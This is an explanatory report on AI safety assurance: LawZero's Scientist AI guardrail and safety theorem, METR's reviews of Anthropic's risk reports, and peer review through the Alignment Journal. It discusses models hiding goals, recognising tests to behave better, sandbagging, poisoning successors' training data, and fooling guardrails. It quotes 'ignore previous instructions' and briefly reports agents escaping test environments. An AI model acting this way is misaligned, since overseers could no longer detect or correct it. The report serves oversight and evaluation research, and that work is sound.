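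Fornasiere and colleagues admit that the requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", that is, from the predictor's answers alone. An outside inspector would probably need access to the training process. The researchers think developers can write a training objective that is invariant by design, and sketch a possible structure, but they haven't shown that it meets the formal definition. Training also has to include questions such as "If you answered 60%, how likely would this event be?", and they describe getting accurate answers to these as an open problem.

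### The guardrail

A predictor without goals could still help someone make a poison. So before the system releases an answer, Q estimates the probability of a harm the designers have specified, both with and without the release. A guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set factor.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q assigns a 55% probability that they would, but also a 30% probability that revealing this would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The method treats saying nothing as the safe choice, but it isn't always safe, for example in a medical emergency.

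### The safety theorem

The guardrail is only as good as Q's estimates of harm. The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that training produces a Q whose guardrail lets serious harm through. Bengio and colleagues call Q dangerous if

logit Pₙ(H | Q in use behind its guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | no answers released) > A.

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and A is the added risk the designers are willing to accept. The formula covers everything the system releases throughout its use, whereas the guardrail evaluates one answer at a time.

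The authors then sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training loss. The theorem uses two numbers:

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, among the randomly initialised networks with which training could start.
- C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band.

According to the theorem, the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most C × R at every step of training. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, this limit is one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. Within each band, the dangerous fraction is at most C × R, so the average across bands is also at most C × R, no matter how training moves predictors between bands.

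The bound requires dangerous predictors to be rare at each level of loss, including the lowest that training reaches. Being rare overall isn't enough, because nearly all random networks predict badly and training searches for the very few that predict well. If one random network in a trillion is dangerous and one in a trillion predicts well, these could be the same networks, in which case every successful training run would produce a dangerous predictor.

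The paper gives no estimate of R or C and states that neither is "directly computable in practice". Researchers can't measure R by drawing random networks, because almost none would predict well enough to fall into the bands that matter. If C were as large as 1/R, the theorem's upper bound on the probability would be 100%.

### Counting coordinated errors

The main reason to expect a small R is that serious harm would usually take many mistakes in the same direction. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, the guardrail has to approve each one, and 1% of the predictors in a band would wrongly approve any given step. If the mistakes are independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰ approves all ten. Bengio and colleagues give a larger example in which a predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. Under the same assumptions, the fraction of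 predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper presents this figure as illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, however, R can be much larger. If one predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it approve all ten steps, then R is at least one in a million, which is 100 trillion times the first figure. Adding more steps wouldn't reduce it. A hidden goal would be such a flaw, and the argument is supposed to settle whether training produces hidden goals.

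The guardrail could also fail through a much more ordinary flaw, without any coordinated deception. It checks for a difference between two estimates of harm. A predictor that hadn't learned how its answers affect people might give the same estimate for both, and the guardrail would then approve everything. If the predictor had learned a lot of chemistry, its answers could do great damage.

The authors would guard against such gaps by making questions about harm a fixed share of the training. They also argue that widespread errors would raise a predictor's loss and move it to another band. But this argument requires dangerous predictors to be rare in that band too. In an appendix, they concede that this rarity "can collapse" if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

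The argument that C is small depends on consequence invariance. Training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident, if being dangerous correlated with something it does reward, such as accuracy. This is a good reason to avoid rewarding consequences, but it doesn't show that the correlation would be weak. The correlation might be strong if, for example, an AI became accurate by learning to plan.

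### What is proved and what remains to be built

| Status | Premises and results |
|---|---|
| Proved | The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R; the exact posterior is consequence-invariant; if Q converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, it rarely ends up confident where the posterior is not |
| Argued for | R and C are small; facts explain the data better than habits of speech; factual wording keeps its meaning in fields with few factual records; at least one of the theories considered is correct |
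| Left to engineering | An algorithm for labelling text; an invariant training process aimed at the posterior; enough computing power to get close to it; audited software around the predictor; evidence that the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect predictor |

The final item is necessary because small risks can compound. If the guardrail lets each answer raise the odds of harm by 1%, and these increases compound, 1,000 answers could raise the odds about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget but leave the details to future work.

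They also give a simpler result, which uses neither R nor C, for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, Q approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as a perfect predictor behind the same guardrail. However, this result doesn't help in judging a predictor trained for a limited time.

The paper excludes several risks:

- People who deliberately misuse an honest predictor.
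- Honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.
- Hazards that the posterior itself fails to recognise.
- A prior or a dataset that someone has engineered to steer the predictor.
- Hostile questions and hidden instructions.
- Agents built on top of the predictor.
- Several predictors that interact.

Hostile questions matter most when Q is used as a guardrail, the use that LawZero promotes. The untrusted agent it supervises chooses which actions to propose, so it can look for ones that Q misjudges. Even if Q's mistakes are uncoordinated, the agent can find and combine them. The authors expect the labelling to give some protection, since Q would treat "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words. That would help against tricks of wording, but not against a plan whose danger Q underestimates.

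### If the right theory is missing

Bengio and others had proved a different bound in a 2025 conference paper, "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?". A forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, explains that the paper's guardrail keeps a set of theories that fit the data well and blocks an action if the most pessimistic of them predicts too much harm. With high probability, the true risk is no greater than that theory's estimate. This holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers and has a prior probability above zero, a condition called realizability.

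Suppose that every theory considered puts the risk of a drug between 1% and 5%, but the risk is 30% for people with a gene that none of the theories mentions. The most pessimistic estimate is still 5%, and the guarantee doesn't apply because the true theory isn't among those considered. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking whether the true theory is included means checking whether the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. It credits the 2025 paper with stating that condition openly and doesn't treat the problem as a refutation.

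The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper still requires a correct theory to be among those the predictor considers. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by allowing any theory that someone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, at any length. That quite plausibly includes a correct theory, but the predictor also has to find it and give it enough weight. Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that gives shorter theories more probability. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, a correct theory that is 1,000 bits longer than a wrong one starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely, and the data have to make up the difference.

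The safety theorem's bound holds even if every theory is wrong, because it measures danger by the posterior and not by the true probabilities. But a posterior that doesn't account for the gene would rate the drug as fairly safe, and a predictor that gave the same rating wouldn't count as dangerous, however many people the drug harmed. Testing the guardrail with a perfect predictor wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the paper uses the posterior to measure that risk too. The paper acknowledges that whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems".

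Measuring safety against the posterior therefore changes where the realizability objection applies, but doesn't answer it. It is still useful because it separates ignorance from deceit. People can reduce an AI's ignorance of a hazard with more data and better experiments, but more data wouldn't necessarily help if the AI knew about the hazard and concealed it.

### Agents built on the predictor

Another forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, criticises the 2025 proposal because a predictor's answers could lead to dangerous agents. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive steps that include building an agent to do it. Under the 2026 design, the guardrail should withhold such an answer if Q recognises the danger and the designers' definition of harm covers it.

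Bengio told Wiblin that, after the guardrail, LawZero plans to build an agent that uses the predictor to find actions that would probably achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He said that the same kind of mathematics could show such an agent to be safe, but the July paper leaves this to future work. An agent that picks the actions Q rates highest from many options will tend to pick some that Q has overrated, even if neither the agent nor Q has a hidden goal.

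Other people could also add goals to the predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* notes that no theorem about training can prevent this. Bengio agrees, and told Wiblin that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to "fend for yourself", so technical safety has to be combined with international agreements.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* also questions whether an AI can learn causes without acting on the world, since two things can be correlated without either causing the other. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. A predictor can also learn from experiments others have run, just as a doctor can learn from a clinical trial without taking part in it. It is harder to answer the post's practical objection that laboratories whose AI can explore for itself will stay ahead.

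### Cost and timing

LawZero has raised about $35 million in donations, according to the summary accompanying Wiblin's interview, while matching the most advanced models would cost billions. Bengio argues that his method need not cost more than current training, because developers could keep most of their techniques and data. The paper's acknowledgements list ARIA among the funders.

Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor shouldn't start from a language model that has already learned to imitate people, so developers couldn't keep their existing models. Retraining such a model on labelled data would be much cheaper, and they suggest it as an experiment. But the argument that dangerous predictors are rare among random networks wouldn't apply to a model that might already have acquired human drives.

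When Wiblin asked what LawZero could do in time, Bengio said the next year or two would require a lot of engineering and more computing power. He argued that with so much at stake, it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success. As with ARIA's programme, this argument justifies funding the work but not yet relying on it.

### The proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues propose experiments to test several of their premises. To test whether the predictor separates facts from claims, researchers would ask it whether X is true and whether somebody said X, and check that the answers differ when they should. They would also reword and translate questions, look for contradictions, and ask it factual questions in fields where the training data consisted mostly of claims.

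To test whether dangerous predictors are rare, researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but the authors acknowledge that finding none wouldn't confirm it without a further argument.

A third test concerns C. Researchers would compare predictors with similar losses and check whether information available to the training process, such as the size of its updates, indicates which ones are dangerous. If it does, training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. Researchers may have no dangerous predictors to study, and would then have to use stand-ins, such as predictors that repeatedly underestimate a particular harm.

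Fornasiere and colleagues say that tests of the individual components, at increasing scales, are under way. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one researchers were building. LawZero does not appear to have published results from any of the proposed tests by early December 2026.

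## Outside reviews of Anthropic's claim that its models pose little risk

LawZero's argument concerns an unfinished system, whereas Anthropic makes safety claims about models that people already use. Since 2025, it has let outsiders examine some of its evidence. Anthropic claims that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, which is more modest than claiming to have solved AI safety. The claim still needs testing, because Anthropic relies on it whenever it keeps a model in use and because much of the evidence is private. Outsiders have to ask Anthropic how it trained a model, whereas they can check Nayebi's theorems themselves.

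### Safety cases and the Nimrod

In a safety case, a developer states a main claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly on these missions", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reader who doubts the main claim can then look for the weak step in the argument. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and LawZero uses the term for its argument about Scientist AI. For an AI model already in use, the smaller claims might be that it can't do great harm, that it has no harmful goals and that safeguards would stop it if it tried to do harm.

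A safety case can also make people feel safer than they are. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot-air duct. The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before, was supposed to identify such dangers but missed this one.

In *The Nimrod Review*, a 2009 investigation for the British government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet had given its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years,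 so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

QinetiQ's approval gave the ministry no information about the aircraft. Readers judging an outside review of an AI company likewise need to know what the reviewers saw, what they asked and whether they were free to publish unfavourable findings.

### METR's first review

Anthropic's main outside reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and October 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but its opinion of the arguments varied widely.

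| Review | Claim under review | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Good enough overall, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several parts weak without more analysis and experiments |
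| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research | Agreed | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, as of July 2026 | Agreed, as a best guess | Far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the first claim in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They argued that Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began, was unreliable at long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They also assessed nine specific routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data. They called the document a "risk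 report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a preset limit.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. Anthropic shared the full report, a draft of its own internal review, samples from its tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability and that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform on a test.

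METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, so that false answers would be harder to give. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR managed only one interview before it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one volunteer's account is only slight reassurance.

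METR then asked for more detail on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the increase in computing power between models, the training of the model's written reasoning, and any reports from whistleblowers. Anthropic said it had received no whistleblower reports of violations related to sabotage. It explained how it had estimated the increase in computing power, but METR couldn't directly verify the figures.

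The question about written reasoning led Anthropic to correct its report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. This reasoning is less useful as evidence if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had read only the report could not have found the mistake. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic discover internal miscommunications.

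Anthropic removed a small amount of technical detail from the public version, mainly about how it trains its models. METR saw both versions, so it could confirm that Anthropic had marked every cut and that the stated reasons were fair. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had withheld about the differences between models. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

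Anthropic's revisions also resolved many of METR's objections. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. The most important remaining doubt was whether Opus 4 could recognise a test and behave better during it without mentioning this in its written reasoning. METR thought this was unlikely to matter in a model this limited. Bowman and colleagues report that the two reviews led Anthropic to substantially revise its list of threats and to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be more trustworthy.

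When METR published the review, it said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. The review could therefore catch honest mistakes much better than lies. Anthropic has also reported that, while preparing material for METR, it found incidents that an earlier internal scan had missed.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

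The second review took about three weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the full report on Opus 4.6 and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

Some of Anthropic's answers settled or reduced an objection. METR had wanted better evidence that Anthropic's training tasks didn't reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic provided the results of automated scans and disclosed that a scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which people then checked briefly. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes.

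METR also compared the report with Anthropic's other publications. In the report, Anthropic said that none of 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. But according to the system card, a technical document Anthropic publishes with each model, five of them had at first called this likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them.

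This survey was Anthropic's main evidence that the model's abilities were limited, and METR considered it too weak for that purpose. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic hadn't examined closely enough whether the model recognised when its behaviour was being tested. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

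Haddon-Cave criticised people for making a similar inference from the Nimrod's 30 years of flight. METR, however, said openly that it relied on the model's clean record, so readers can judge how strong that evidence is. A few weeks of ordinary use provide little evidence about harm that would take months to appear, or that a model would attempt only in rare circumstances.

Anthropic withheld five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought disclosing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much, although METR would have released part of one passage. When Anthropic reviewed METR's own text, METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about training. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

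Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and the revision resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the original. Publishing both is good practice because if a reviewer comments only on the corrected version, readers can't tell how many of the mistakes the company would have caught without help.

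METR's May 2026 review was harsher. It covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI might take over research and development, and it drew on further private material from Anthropic as well as some from the previous review. METR found that the section relied on a staff survey with too few people, overly coarse answer options and unhelpfully framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The section overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work.

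METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Anthropic agreed to revise the section. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which takes the planned changes into account, still finds that the argument doesn't adequately support the conclusion.

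All of these independent reviews confirmed that the risk was low, but reporting only that would leave out the reviewers' assessments of Anthropic's reasoning. A company may be right about its current model even if its argument is weak, but relying on the same argument would not protect anyone if the next model were dangerous.

### The October 2026 verdict

In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed. It also lists reasons for doubt, such as the possibility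 that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

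Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or to training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

A company and its reviewer can both call a risk "low" even if the reviewer has accepted only part of the company's argument and so has far less reason for confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires a model to have dangerous goals, to be capable of acting on them, and to get past the safeguards. If each of these has a 1% chance and they are independent, the risk is one in a million. A reviewer who accepts only the 1% estimate for capability can conclude only that the risk is at most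 1%.

The argument that models are too limited to pose much risk will also stop working as they improve. A claim of low risk will then have to rest on the model's aims and the safeguards, which METR found least convincing.

### Access, redactions and vetoes

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, and can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish.

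Giving up the veto matters even though Anthropic never used it on METR's four reviews. A reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. A veto can also mislead the public. If a company blocks the two unfavourable reviews out of five, readers see three favourable ones and may never learn that the others existed. In early 2026 Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was in progress, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

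Redactions become a bigger problem as access improves, because reviewers see more that the company wants to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, describes a much deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

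The deeper access also affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions without the private evidence. With the 2025 review, readers could compare METR's opinion with a largely complete public report. Now they have to rely more on METR's judgment, so its competence and independence matter more.

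Other arrangements have given companies less control over the results. In early 2026 METR studied the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve publication, though METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

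### Independence and pay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. If a bank dislikes its supervisors' findings, it can't ask them to leave.

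Gyges also doubts that METR is independent, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors are much stricter. According to Gyges, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

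Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, which addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. As of 2025, METR said that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free access to their models. Financial auditors, by contrast, usually take payment from the companies they audit, and some have been reluctant to upset an important client. Even without payment, METR needs access to Anthropic's models and staff to do its work, and it could lose that access if the relationship deteriorated.

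METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's work and called its argument inadequate, which is some evidence that it isn't simply approving what Anthropic writes. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time. That could be because the risk really was low or because METR was willing to criticise everything except the conclusion, and readers can't tell which from the reviews alone. It would help if reviewers without ties to METR or Anthropic examined the same evidence and wrote down their conclusions before seeing METR's. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, but their work will provide a second opinion only if it covers the same questions.

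Independence also can't make up for a lack of good tests. After AI agents had escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. An accountant can compare a company's stated cash with its bank balance, but METR has no comparable figure for a model's aims. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can argue about it and develop common standards. Publishing is harder when the most informative evidence is also the most commercially sensitive.

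### Levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of checking. Accountants therefore state how much assurance they offer. In a "limited assurance" engagement, they report only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. For "reasonable assurance", they do more work and can say that the accounts are right in all important respects.

Researchers have proposed similar scales for AI. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues compare minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive ways for outsiders to check whether a company follows its own safety policy. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors at the first level examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at the fourth continuously verify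 a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's reviews of the risk reports are among the less thorough kinds of outside check, since they covered particular claims over a few weeks and relied on Anthropic's honesty. A team placed inside the company can check more continuously, but METR would also need ways to confirm answers without relying on the people who gave them. For example, it could choose which employees to interview instead of waiting for volunteers, take its own samples from company records, and rerun important experiments. This would be expensive and expose more company secrets, so a company may reasonably accept less checking for a model with limited abilities than for one that could do serious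 damage.

A stated level would make a verdict such as "low risk" easier to interpret. Readers of the October 2026 review would know that it rested on a single document without having to find the note on scope. A higher level would mean that auditors had checked the company's evidence more thoroughly, but not that the evidence was good enough. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, auditors can confirm every recorded result and still misjudge the model.

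## Peer review of alignment research and the Alignment Journal

METR could question Anthropic's staff and ask for unpublished data, but an academic peer reviewer usually sees only the paper, has a few weeks to review it, and gets little reward for reading it closely. Most public safety proposals get no more scrutiny than that, and many get less. In 2026 a group of researchers launched the Alignment Journal to improve peer review of alignment research.

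### Where researchers take their proposals

| Venue | Who judges | What they mainly check | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning conference | Volunteers, many of whom have their own papers in the same round | Novelty, method and experiments | Errors in long proofs; whether the result matters for more powerful AI |
| Workshop | Volunteers, often within a fortnight | Whether the idea is interesting and on topic | Anything that takes days to find |
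| Preprint server | Moderators | Whether it is scholarly work in the right subject | Whether it is correct |
| Alignment Forum, an online forum for the field | Anyone who chooses to comment | Whatever interests them | Flaws in posts that few people read |
| Grant panel | Experts and the funder's staff | The plan, the team and the cost | Errors in work that nobody has done yet |

The Alignment Journal has an interest in finding fault with conferences and forums, but its criticisms are plausible. It says that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, and that only the most popular forum posts reliably get expert review. Conference rules can also limit what reviewers read. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* require authors to include every proof but warn that reviewers may not read past page 12. The mistaken limit in Nayebi's theorem about many-round games was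 in an appendix, which a reviewer with a dozen papers to judge might not read.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews the papers. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

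These rates seem tolerable only because both committees rejected most papers. Two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers at random would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.225 × 0.775). In 2014 the committees disagreed on 26%, so each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted (about 13% of all papers, out of 22.5%). In 2021 a second committee would have replaced about half of the conference's programme.

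Cortes and Lawrence later tracked the 2014 papers and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result suggests that acceptance at a conference is better evidence that a paper isn't poor than that it is especially good.

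Neither experiment tested whether reviewers notice errors. Two committees can agree on a paper because both missed the same flaw. Leading conferences accepted many of the defences that later failed under attack.

### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, who decide what to publish, and seven advisers. It began with theory papers. According to its September announcement, a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark is removed from the paper. The claim might be a theorem, a protocol with an analysed guarantee or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Editors reject essays that set out an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

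The journal also invites impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published results. This is valuable because critics of a safety proposal often have nowhere to publish except a forum. CSER's reply to the halting-problem argument seems to fit the scope well. But editors decline papers that attack defences without engaging with theory, so a study like Nasr and colleagues' might have to go elsewhere.

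When a reader asked about replications, an organiser answered that the journal didn't yet plan to support them, because it wanted a narrow scope at launch. The organiser also thought replication mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but was willing to leave the question to the editors. Under this policy, the journal might consider a failed replication as a refutation, but it wouldn't accept a successful one. Readers therefore can't tell whether an unchallenged result has been replicated several times or not at all.

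### Paying reviewers and naming them

In April the Alignment Journal proposed paying most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. One possible schedule starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early, would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the published summary.

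The page count excludes appendices, where proofs in theoretical papers tend to appear. A reviewer would earn the same for a 20-page paper with no appendix as for one with 60 pages of proofs in its appendix. The organisers say they would handle long appendices with guidelines on "effective page length", and these would need to work well for the payments to buy careful checking of proofs.

Paying reviewers has other risks. Editors might favour their friends, and reviewers might feel that a favourable report pays better. Some government employees and foreign students also can't accept the money. The organisers call the scheme an experiment and say they may scrap it.

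The journal's other main innovation is to publish each accepted paper with a reviewer's short assessment for readers, which covers the paper's contribution, caveats and relation to earlier work. The organisers first called this a "reviewer abstract", but MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) call it a "review summary" in *The Alignment Journal*.

The organisers had tried the idea at the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, offering reviewers $100 for each one. Abram Demski's paper there was about when a decision-making procedure would choose to keep itself unchanged. Demski wrote in the paper's own abstract that earlier proofs were unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, wrote that Demski's theorems also "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny", including the assumption that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate.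 An outsider deciding how far to trust a theorem needs to know about such assumptions, which acceptance alone wouldn't reveal.

Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording. This gives them something like the veto that Anthropic used to hold over METR's reviews, though a weaker one, because an author who uses it also loses the publication. Editors who want to keep a good paper may press the reviewer to soften a criticism. At ODYSSEY there was little conflict over wording.

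The Alignment Journal keeps reviewers anonymous during review. If it accepts a paper, it names them by default, so they share some of the blame if the paper turns out to be wrong. If it rejects the paper, it keeps their names secret, and the authors may make the discussion public. The organisers acknowledge that an anonymous reviewer could still get a good paper rejected unfairly. The journal also publishes no summary for a rejected paper, so the public may never learn why a prominent safety claim failed review.

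### Conflicts of interest in a small field

In its April plans, the journal said it had not yet decided its policy on conflicts of interest. By September it had arranged for the full editorial board to hear appeals, and for an adviser acting as ombudsman to hear complaints against editors.

A paper under review in October shows why the policy matters. It examines the limitations of many proposed ways to control superintelligent AI, including Scientist AI, provably safe AI and the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the journal's eight senior editors, helped develop the assistance game, the framework behind the Off-Switch Game. The journal can easily keep him away from the paper, but it is harder to find a reviewer who understands all of these approaches and has no stake in any of them.

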